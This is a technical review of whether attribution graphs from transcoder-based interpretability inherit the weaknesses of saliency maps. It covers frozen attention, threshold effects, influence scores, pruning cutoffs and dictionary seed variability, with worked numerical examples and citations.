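Recent work still requires an explanation to depend on the learned weights, and still accepts the finding against altered backward rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score inputs, gives Guided Backprop as its example of a sanity-check failure and attributes the failure to the modified rule. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that such methods often produce nearly identical maps after randomization, but interprets the maps as representing the input information that the network used, rather than as scores for the inputs. The cascading test is still routinely used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from its own image transformer and finds that they change considerably.

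Saliency maps can be fragile only if the gradient can differ between two nearby inputs with the same output. This requires nonlinear steps between the variable being differentiated with respect to and the quantity being explained. Sharp switches such as ReLUs make the fragility worse, as does a large number of inputs. If every step is linear, the gradient is constant, although gradient-times-input still varies in proportion to the input.

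Insensitivity to the later weights and to the chosen output has a narrower cause, a backward rule that discards or separates signs. Altering the backward pass is not enough to cause it, as DeepLIFT shows. Attribution graphs also alter the backward pass, by holding attention and normalization constant. The effect usually builds up over many layers, but in Nie and colleagues' random network a single layer of filters was enough, because each filter covered such a small patch.

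The faint outline of the input appears under different conditions. The method must multiply by the input, the map must show each product separately, and the reader or metric must ignore the signs. Sometimes a map that survives randomization is correct, because a skip connection has preserved the output or because the task gives even an untrained network only one thing to respond to.

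## The case that attribution graphs inherit these failures

Some researchers expect newer interpretability methods to fail as saliency maps did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, groups saliency maps with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit discovery (the search for the parts of a model that produce a behavior). It says they all share "a general statistical fragility", and that SAEs "inherit standard machine-learning pathologies" such as overfitting. But it gives different causes for the problem, since many explanations fit the same data with saliency maps and SAEs, while with circuits the model itself often has several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behavior. The paper gives a reason to be suspicious of attribution graphs but doesn't identify how a graph would fail. The more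 specific arguments concern the graph's edges, nodes and influence scores.

### Derivatives at a single prompt

An edge is still gradient-times-input, with features in place of pixels, and it describes the model at one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation and write that, measured against their ideal of a graph whose edges hold on every prompt, their work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

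A first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope of a function at the chosen point. The local replacement model matches the original model's values, but generally not its slopes, because the method treats attention and normalization as constants. For example, if an attention head multiplies a quantity $v$ by an attention weight $w$, and both depend on the input, the true derivative of the product is $wv' + w'v$, but the local replacement model keeps only $wv'$.

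Attention can also reproduce the flip seen in the max function, where credit moved from one input to the other while the output stayed the same. When a head chooses between two positions with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weight on the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

This is the same curve as the gradient of the smoothed max function. If $s_1$ is larger by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose a name occurs twice in a prompt, and the same feature is equally active at both places and would add 2.0 to the target if either place received all the attention. The edges are then 1.76 and 0.24. If a small change to the prompt reverses the difference in scores, the edges become 0.24 and 1.76. The target still receives 2.0, but the larger edge now comes from the other occurrence of the name. This example follows from the formula, and experiments would have to show how small a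 change could cause the reversal in a real model.

Perturbation experiments give some idea of how far the local description holds. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of perturbations in the local replacement model with their effects in the original model. Even one layer after a perturbation, the normalized squared error was about 0.4, where 0 would be a perfect match. Over further layers, the predicted size of the effects could be badly wrong, and larger dictionaries made this worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible.

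Other experiments are weaker evidence for the edges than they seem. Researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether downstream features respond as the graph predicts, but they keep attention patterns fixed, just as the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this nearly guarantees the predicted direct effect, so the real test is whether the indirect effects, through other features, also occur.

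Edge attribution patching, a related method, scores a connection between two parts of a model by multiplying a gradient by how much an activation changes when the prompt is altered. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared these scores on GPT-2 small with exact scores, computed by actually replacing the activations. The exact scores varied a great deal between prompts, and the gradient approximation added further noise. The researchers write that methods that build circuits from such scores "inherit this variability and further amplify it".

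The comparison with attribution graphs is limited because edge attribution patching uses whole attention heads and MLPs instead of features, its gradients pass through the MLPs, and its circuit is meant to cover many prompts. The exact scores also varied, so some of the instability did not come from gradients.

### Features that switch off

In the earlier example, a target feature had a threshold of 1.4 and a pre-activation of 1.5, made up of 2.0 from feature 1, 0.4 from feature 2 and −0.9 from an error node. Suppose a slight rewording of the prompt lowers feature 1's activation from 2 to 1.85 and changes nothing else in the sum. The pre-activation becomes 1.85 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 1.35, which is below the threshold, so the target's activation drops from 1.5 to 0. Its node and all its edges disappear from the graph.

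The original model has no such threshold. It runs its own MLP, whose output may hardly change. If so, the error node at the target's layer makes up for what the target used to contribute. For example, the target might add 2 to the answer's logit per unit of activation, while the MLP's true contribution to that logit falls only from 4.0 to 3.9.

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Before | After |
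|---|---|---|
| Target feature | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Other features in the layer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error node | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Total (the MLP's true contribution) | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The total changed by 2.5%, while the part that comes from readable features fell from 3.8 to 0.8.

The loss also affects nodes further back, because error nodes have no inputs. Feature 1's influence on the output was about 0.50, of which 0.30 went through the target. If the error node takes over the target's share of the output's normalized input, feature 1 is left with roughly the 0.20 from its direct edge. Its influence has fallen by about 60%, although its activation has fallen by only 7.5%. Pruning with the default cutoff would then remove it from the graph. Someone comparing the two graphs could easily conclude that the model had solved the two prompts in different ways.

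In one way this is worse than the max function, whose gradient flips because the function depends on a different input on each side of the switch. Here the threshold belongs to the transcoder, and the MLP's behavior need not change abruptly at that point. Ladner and Althoff (2026) object to the error terms for a similar reason in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that correcting the transcoder separately for each prompt partly defeats its purpose, which was to reproduce the model's mechanism. In the example, the local replacement model matches the original exactly on both prompts, which hides that the transcoder stopped explaining most of the MLP's contribution.

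This problem is worse in some dictionaries than in others. A JumpReLU feature drops from its threshold to zero at once. TopK dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the largest pre-activations at each token, so a feature can also drop to zero because another one has overtaken it. With a plain ReLU, the activation shrinks gradually to zero and the outgoing edges shrink with it.

It is harder to say how often a feature sits close enough to its threshold for this to matter. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, or about 4,700 for a 20-token prompt. Some of these are probably near their thresholds on any prompt. But features often come in groups with similar roles, like the three that responded to "Digital", and if one drops out, the path can still run through the others.

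Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that replacing one token could change most of the strongest SAE features. They wrote that "the same vulnerabilities likely extend to other variants such as transcoders", because training does not reward robustness in either kind of dictionary. They left testing this to future work.

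Ladner and Althoff then tested transcoders from four models. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Their measure of overlap divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Averaged over layers, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 depending on the model, so about 15 to 18 of the 20 features stayed. That is still real turnover for a single synonym. The model's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of these replacements, so some of the turnover probably reflects changes in the model's computation.

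The results don't show that thresholds are to blame. The GPT-2 transcoder, which uses a plain ReLU, kept the most features, as one would expect if jumps were the problem. But the GPT-2 SAE also uses a ReLU, according to Ladner and Althoff, and it kept the fewest of all the dictionaries they tested, with an overlap of 0.37. A list of the 20 most active features also has its own cutoff and isn't a graph, so a feature can leave the list and still have a strong edge to the output.

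### Influence without signs

Like the saliency methods that failed the randomization tests, attribution graphs use an altered backward pass. The alteration discards information, as the "Aunt Sally" prompt showed. Ameisen and colleagues report the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph leaves out how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Two models that attend to the same places for different reasons could therefore have the same graph.

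But the saliency methods that ignored the later layers had the more specific fault of dropping or separating signs in the backward pass. The edges of an attribution graph keep their signs. Sixt and colleagues note that plain gradients and gradient-times-input do not converge to a single direction, so there is little reason to expect the edges to converge.

The influence score is different, because it discards signs before it combines the edges. It normally takes absolute values, but Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero. With $a_s$ for the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ for the derivative in the edge, the variant is

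$$A_{t,s} = \frac{[a_s\, w_{s \to t}]^+}{\sum_r [a_r\, w_{r \to t}]^+}$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ turns negative numbers into zero and $r$ runs over all the sources of the target. This has the same form as the LRP rule that Sixt and colleagues analyzed, with features in place of neurons. The absolute-value version differs in the numbers it keeps, but it too gives a matrix with no negative entries.

To see what repeated multiplication could do, take a graph with two nodes in each layer and the same normalized weights between every pair of neighboring layers:

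$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows how much each target draws on the two sources a given number of steps back. Each row is for one target and each column for one source, except the last column, which shows the gap between the targets' shares from source 1.

| Steps back | Target 1 | Target 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.70 |
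| 2 | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.34, 0.66) | 0.49 |
| 3 | (0.78, 0.22) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.34 |
| 4 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.24 |
| 7 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.61, 0.39) | 0.08 |

One step back, the two targets depend on different sources, but from four steps on, source 1 ranks first for both. If real graphs behaved like this, early nodes would rank in nearly the same order over long paths whatever the target, and pruning would tend to keep the same early nodes for any answer. This is deduced from the formula, not measured. One could test it by comparing the influence rankings for a likely and an unlikely next token on the same prompt, as Sixt and colleagues did with saliency maps for the correct class and a random one.

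Absolute values could speed up the convergence because they stop small edges from canceling. Suppose a target has one edge of 5 and 1,000 edges of size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. With their signs, the small edges add up to zero. With absolute values, they add up to 10 and make up two thirds of the target's normalized input. If other targets receive the same background of small edges, their rows resemble each other from the start. Guided Backprop reproduced the input image for a similar reason.

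The main reply is that paths in attribution graphs are short. An edge can skip many layers through the residual stream, so a deep model doesn't necessarily give a deep graph. Alongside the two graphs for the "Copenhagen" prompt, Ameisen and colleagues list the average path length from the tokens to the output as 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In the example above, the difference is 0.49 after two steps and 0.24 after four. Influence also sums over paths of every length, so a strong direct edge still counts in full.

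This is a good reply for cross-layer transcoders and a weaker one for per-layer transcoders, whose graph for that prompt contained the chain of seven Copenhagen features. Even in a six-layer network, Sixt and colleagues found that the LRP rule removed practically all differences between random starting vectors, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. How quickly a graph converges also depends on how much its targets share sources. Targets with entirely separate sources need not become alike, and features at different tokens share sources only through attention, which should slow convergence.

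Short paths would offer less protection if removing negative terms directly caused the failures. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* gives that explanation. It builds on an earlier proof that Guided Backprop reconstructs the input of a random network with a single layer of filters, and extends the proof to LRP and similar methods. The closest equivalent in a graph would be an influence score that mostly reflects how active each source is. The available evidence is against this. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features, influence predicted the change in the model's output better than activation or direct edges to the output did.

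That experiment had only one target per prompt, the output, so it couldn't show whether different targets get the same ranking. The correlation of 0.72 between influence and the measured effects of features on one another is more relevant because it covers many targets. It makes complete convergence unlikely, but partial convergence is still possible. Some features may matter to nearly everything downstream, and a score that ignored the target would still be accurate for those.

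## The case that frozen, linear edges avoid them

Saliency maps were fragile because of nonlinear steps between the input and the output. An edge of an attribution graph contains no such steps, because the method freezes attention and normalization and replaces the MLPs with transcoders. This is why Ameisen and colleagues call attribution in their setup "a well-defined, principled operation". If a source feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to the target's pre-activation doubles, and no other source's edge to that target changes. The second derivatives that Ghorbani and colleagues blamed for fragility are zero for these edges.

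### Exact sums

In a transformer, ordinary gradient-times-input scores often fail to add up to the quantity they explain, and normalization is one reason. The sum of the scores measures how the output would respond if the whole input grew slightly. Normalization cancels such growth, so the scores add up to almost nothing. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) derives the exact relation for layer normalization:

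$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $R(y_i)$ are the scores of the normalization step's outputs, $R(x_i)$ are the scores of its inputs, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only a hundred-thousandth of the total output score reaches the inputs.

Freezing a normalization's denominator can make the scores add up to the output, but it ignores how the inputs affect the denominator. Suppose a simplified normalization divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the target uses only the first output, 0.6. With the true gradient, gradient-times-input gives the two inputs scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which cancel. With the denominator frozen at 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.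 But raising the second input from 4 to 5 would lower the first output from 0.60 to 0.51, even though the second input's frozen score is 0.

Saliency methods can use the same technique. *Playing the network backward* (2026), an attribution framework, also treats the normalization statistics as constants. It blocks gradients through the attention scores as well, so relevance flows only through the content the heads copy.

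An exact sum does not guarantee a stable explanation, however. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output at both points, but all the credit moves from one input to the other. The second derivatives are also zero at both points, because the function is linear on either side of its corner. The explanation is fragile because two nearby points can fall on different linear pieces.

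The local replacement model is also rebuilt for every prompt, with new constants. So besides linearity, the case for attribution graphs needs evidence that the coefficients of these linear functions stay nearly the same between similar prompts.

### What can change inside an edge

The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues provide the missing part of the argument, because they split a feature's contribution into a factor that depends on the input and a factor that training has fixed. Including normalization, the contribution along the direct path and the contribution through one attention head are

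$$\underbrace{\frac{a_s}{n_t}}_{\text{varies}}\;\underbrace{\left(f_{dec}\cdot f'_{enc}\right)}_{\text{fixed}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{a_s\,\alpha}{n_h\,n_t}}_{\text{varies}}\;\underbrace{\left(W_{OV} f_{dec}\right)\cdot f'_{enc}}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\alpha$ is the attention weight, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The normalization denominators at the inputs of the head and the target are $n_h$ and $n_t$.

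Each quantity that varies only multiplies or divides the contribution, so the formula does not magnify small changes in these quantities. If a small change to the prompt raises the activation by 2% and both denominators by 1%, and lowers the attention weight by 3%, the contribution through the head falls by about 3%.

The signs are even more stable. Activations and attention weights are never negative, and the denominators are positive, so the fixed factor alone determines whether a path excites or inhibits the target. A feature that excites another along the direct path on one prompt can't inhibit it along that path on any other. The gradient of a saliency map has no such guarantee. (An edge that combines several paths can still change sign, if attention shifts from an exciting path to an inhibiting one.)

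Freezing alone would not achieve this. *Playing the network backward* also freezes the gates in the MLPs. Many transformers use GELU, a nonlinear function that multiplies a neuron's input by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is 0.69 when the input is 0.5, and 0.31 when the input is −0.5. The backward pass is linear in both cases, but the coefficient is less than half as large in the second, and a path through an MLP adds up the effects of thousands of such neurons. Transcoders remove these gates from the edges, although the nonlinearity returns at the nodes, where a feature can fall below its threshold and turn off.

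The argument is therefore strong for the direct path between two features at the same token. It is weaker for paths through attention heads, because $\alpha$ can change sharply. In the earlier example of a repeated name, reversing two attention scores swapped edges of 1.76 and 0.24.

### Reading the fixed weights alone

If part of an edge is the same on every prompt, researchers might hope to read that part from the weights without running any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. An experiment on one prompt can't show whether English surnames would activate it too, but the fixed weights include the direct connections from both surname features.

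They also compared encoder vectors with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the best matches included "chenko", "kowski" and "zyk", all endings of European surnames. In nine blind case studies, they then tried to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. By combining fixed weights with activations, they correctly concluded that one feature fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They also report a case where the method led them to a wrong description.

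The main obstacle is interference. All features share the same residual stream, so almost any two have a nonzero dot product, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features never active at the same time. Such a weight is stable but probably has no effect on what the model does.

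To filter out interference, they rescaled each fixed weight $V_{s \to t}$ by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{s \to t}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the weight between two features by the source's average activation, weighted by the target's. A weight of 5 becomes 0 if the two features are never active together, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if that average is 20. For a feature that promotes names of games, the rescaled connections were much easier to interpret than the raw ones. But many extremely small weights also became strong, so the ranking depends heavily on the activation statistics.

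Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that this makes the result sensitive to the choice of text. They work from the weights instead, and trust a connection only if it is an outlier, with a threshold of three standard deviations. They use these connections to find tokens that might activate a feature, then run the model to check whether those tokens do. This check is needed because even outlying connections don't always hold across contexts.

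This weakens the argument from fixed weights. These weights are hard to interpret without activations, and activations vary with the prompt. An attribution graph is readable largely because it shows only the features active on one prompt, which hides most of the interference.

### Exact for which model?

The sums are exact for the local replacement model, but the original model may compute the same values in another way. One of the blind case studies shows how much transcoders can miss. It examines a feature in GPT-2 small that responds to "caught" as a participle, as in "He was caught", and hardly at all to "He caught the ball". Dunefsky and colleagues measured the feature's activation on both sentences, first in the original model and then with transcoders replacing all the preceding MLPs.

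| Sentence | Original model | With transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The transcoders lost much of the grammatical distinction. An attribution graph for the second sentence would still add up exactly, because its error nodes correct every MLP output. But those nodes would probably have to supply most of the missing suppression, and nobody can interpret them. Such a graph always adds up exactly, however much or little of the computation its features explain, so evidence about the original model has to come from elsewhere, such as the interventions whose effects the influence scores predicted fairly well.

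Freezing attention has a similar drawback. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, and their method does not explain such changes. A reader who didn't know this could easily conclude that the word hardly matters.

One defense of freezing attention patterns is that it lets researchers first explain what the model does given those patterns, and then explain the patterns themselves. The second task is harder to make linear because an attention score multiplies a vector from one position by a vector from another. The natural unit of explanation is therefore a pair of features. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

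### The comparison with Guided Backprop

Guided Backprop also altered the backward pass, and its maps barely depended on the network's final layers. Freezing could carry the same risk, but it alters the pass differently. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, points out that Guided Backprop can miss inputs that count against the output because it discards negative signals. Freezing blocks certain routes, such as those through the attention scores, whatever the signal is, and leaves signals on the other routes unchanged, including their signs.

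The frozen backward pass is therefore linear, so flipping the sign of its starting vector flips the sign of every edge it produces. By contrast, Guided Backprop's backward pass is nonlinear because of its extra ReLU, as Sixt and colleagues note. Nie and colleagues observe that in a linear model, which has no ReLUs, Guided Backprop reduces to the plain gradient. The route between two nodes of an attribution graph is a linear model of this kind, so applying Guided Backprop's rule there would have no effect.

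The final layer also enters the graph explicitly. Each possible next token $k$ has an unembedding vector $u_k$, which the model uses to turn the residual stream into that token's logit. Leaving out normalization, a feature's direct edge to the logit is $a_s\,(f_{dec} \cdot u_k)$. Suppose the feature's activation $a_s$ is 2, its decoder vector $f_{dec}$ is (1, 0.5), and the unembedding vectors are (0.9, 0.2) for "cat" and (−0.4, 0.6) for "truck". The edge is then 2.0 to "cat" and −0.2 to "truck", whereas Guided Backprop would give nearly the same map for both answers.

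Randomizing the weights would change such an edge a great deal. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in magnitude, which is about 0.03 for Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions. If the trained vectors had a similarity of 0.5, replacing $u_k$ with a random vector of the same length would typically shrink the edge to about a sixteenth of its size and randomize its sign. Paths through attention heads are similarly sensitive because they contain the model's $W_{OV}$ matrices.

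The case is weaker for the direct path between two features, because its fixed factor, $f_{dec} \cdot f'_{enc}$, comes entirely from the transcoders. If someone randomizes the original model but keeps the transcoders, this factor stays the same, and the contribution changes only if the source's activation or the normalization does. Random weights must therefore change the coefficients of edges to the output and of paths through attention, but they need not change those of every edge in the graph.

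The interpretation may stay the same even when the numbers change a lot. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, for example, the outline of the bird survived randomization. That effect was strongest for sparse inputs, and feature activations are extremely sparse. An inactive feature has no outgoing edges whatever the weights are, and a very active one tends to have large edges even with random weights.

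For example, suppose two features with activations of 10 and 0.5 have direct edges to the same output, and we replace the learned weights with independent draws from the same normal distribution. The more active feature will still have the larger edge in absolute value about 97% of the time. The influence score also ignores signs. If only the unembedding weights are random, all the features keep their activations and labels, so a person could well interpret the randomized graph the same way as the original.

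## The case that the weaknesses move into the feature dictionary and the pruning

An attribution graph depends on a trained dictionary and a pruning cutoff, which have no real counterpart in a saliency map. So even if every edge is sound given the nodes, the explanation can change while the prompt and the model stay exactly the same, because somebody retrained the dictionary or moved a threshold. (The nearest equivalent among saliency methods is the reference input of integrated gradients, which the researcher also has to pick.)

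### What the cutoff hides

Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The versions differ in the node threshold, which is the share of total influence that the nodes kept after pruning must account for.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
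| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph. Input from error nodes and pruned nodes lowers the score.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the number of nodes by 2.5, and lowering it to 0.7 halves the number. Completeness changes much less, because a few nodes have most of the influence. The 27 nodes in the smallest graph have roughly 70% of it, an average of 2.6% each. The 99 nodes added between 0.9 and 0.95 have about 5%, an average of 0.05% each. Many nodes in that range have similar, tiny scores, so a threshold there separates nodes that differ very little in influence.

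All four versions use the same ranking of nodes, so a stricter threshold only removes nodes. The graphs can't contradict each other outright, but someone who sees only the smallest could easily conclude that the model uses one path where the largest shows several.

### Edges that survive many cutoffs

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, treats the choice of threshold as a source of statistical uncertainty. The method computes one attribution graph for a prompt and prunes it under $B$ different settings, each a pair of a node threshold and an edge threshold. Every edge $e$ then gets a stability score:

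$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right]$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that remain under setting $b$. The score is simply the fraction of settings that the edge survives. Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus, or core. Parekh calls edges that survive at least half of the settings contingent, and the rest noise.

The consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs, and Parekh reports that it retains comparable influence. The figure matches an analysis in which 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, survived all three pruning settings. Those edges kept 78% of the full graph's total absolute edge weight. However, each pruned graph contained the next smaller one, so the consensus was just the smallest graph. Parekh points out this problem and found that the nested consensus equaled a single setting's graph on all 70 prompts. The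 factor of 40 therefore seems to reflect mostly how fast graphs grow as the thresholds loosen.

Parekh's runs with nine settings are more informative. Some settings are strict about nodes and lenient about edges, and others are the reverse, so no pruned graph has to contain another. On average, two prunings of the same graph shared only about a third of their combined edges. The consensus still kept 81% of the total edge weight on Gemma-2-2B and 89% on Llama-3.2-1B, and on most prompts it differed from every individual pruning.

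Total edge weight is a weak measure, though, because it counts a large edge in full even if the edge hardly affects the answer. On 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus failed to beat random sets of equally many edges from the union. Parekh got better evidence from a patching experiment, which copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer into the original run and measured how far the logits moved toward that other answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, against 6.8 for equally many random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union. The consensus nodes clearly affect the model's output, but they produce only 57% of the union's average shift.

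CIRCUS varies only the two thresholds and keeps the prompt, model, dictionary, frozen attention patterns and influence formula the same. A score of 1 therefore means that an edge survived every cutoff on the list, but another dictionary might not contain the two features it connects. The prompts were short factual completions, run on models with one to two billion parameters.

### Another seed, another dictionary

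Training a dictionary starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so ideally it wouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired their features one to one. They counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) and its two decoder vectors did too.

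Two SAEs trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the share was 42%. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

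Small dictionaries are far more reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% for an SAE with 15 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the rate falls from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, and increasing that number alone reduced the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

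Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations exactly from different features, and the resulting graphs can show different causes. Suppose an MLP writes the vector (4, 1, 1). One dictionary has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with activations of 4, 1 and 1. A second has the features (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, with activations of 3, 3 and 0. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, yet no feature of one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature of the other. If a later feature has the encoder vector (1, 0, 0), its incoming edges are 4, 0 and 0 in the first graph, which shows a single cause, and 2, 2 and 0 in the second, which shows two equal causes. Because the edges sum to exactly 4 in both graphs, the sums give no reason to prefer either.

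Transcoders have the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. The table gives the features that had a match in the other run, based on the same cosine threshold that Paulo and Belrose used.

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
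|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | about 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | about 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | about 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | about 2% | 13.7% |

The last column matters most here, because only active features become nodes. With a million features, more than 86% of the activations came from features that the second run did not reproduce. A graph's explanation might change by less than that, because the figure is based on matching vectors in one layer, and two features that miss the cosine threshold could still have the same label and do the same job. But if a researcher names a particular feature as a step in the computation, another training run might not produce that feature.

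### Size, architecture and geometry

Larger dictionaries also split concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the dictionaries grew. A small dictionary might give one "say during" node where a large one gives several, each for a different kind of context.

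The type of transcoder changes the graph too. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. Completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes, was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders.

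A better score doesn't guarantee a more faithful graph. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph left out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known, that a CLT can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. For example, if a model first computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C, a CLT could learn an early feature for "A and B and C" that writes directly to the later layer. The output would be correct, but the graph would omit the intermediate step.

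Even among CLTs, the rule that decides which features may be active determines where the nodes are. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four such rules on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. One rule keeps 10 features active per token in every layer, while another keeps the 360 strongest features across all layers. Under the second rule, an average of 14.4 features were active in layer 16 and only 0.9 in layer 36. With JumpReLU, the layer averages ranged from 1.35 to 28.5. The same prompt could therefore have ten nodes per token in the last layer or hardly any, depending on the rule. The second rule reconstructed the MLPs slightly better overall and gave more complete graphs, which is a reason to prefer it, but there is no similar reason to prefer one seed over another.

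All of these dictionaries may also miss structure that isn't a list of separate features. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode published a joint review of circuit research. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model's activations, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. Their example is addition, where earlier work found evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, roughly as one adds angles on a clock. On a clock face with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, and adding angles gives the last digit of the sum for all 100 pairs of digits. For example, 6 and 9 sit at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540, or 180 after a full turn, the position of 5.

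Attribution graphs for addition look more like a lookup table. One feature responds to 6 and 9 as the last digits and promotes answers ending in 5, and other features cover other pairs. The lookup table and the clock method both predict the right answer, but the graph doesn't show that 6 + 9 and 7 + 9 might be neighboring cases of a single operation. Ameisen and colleagues are less worried. They regard their features as more and less precise versions of the clock method, and suggest that some features they found hard to interpret could be artifacts of the periodic structure.

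Such artifacts can be hard to tell from real mechanisms. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" alongside dedicated rhyme features. Lindsey and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the model combines these rough cues or whether the transcoder has split up a single cue.

They also found that the dictionary and the cutoff interact. For a given graph size, the best results came from training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest. Training a sparser transcoder and pruning less gave a graph of the same size that explained less.

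### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the MLPs' own neurons as nodes instead of dictionary features. The neurons are already part of the model, so the method has no reconstruction errors and needs no second training run whose seed could affect the results. As in attribution graphs, the backward pass freezes attention patterns and normalization. It also freezes the gates inside the MLPs.

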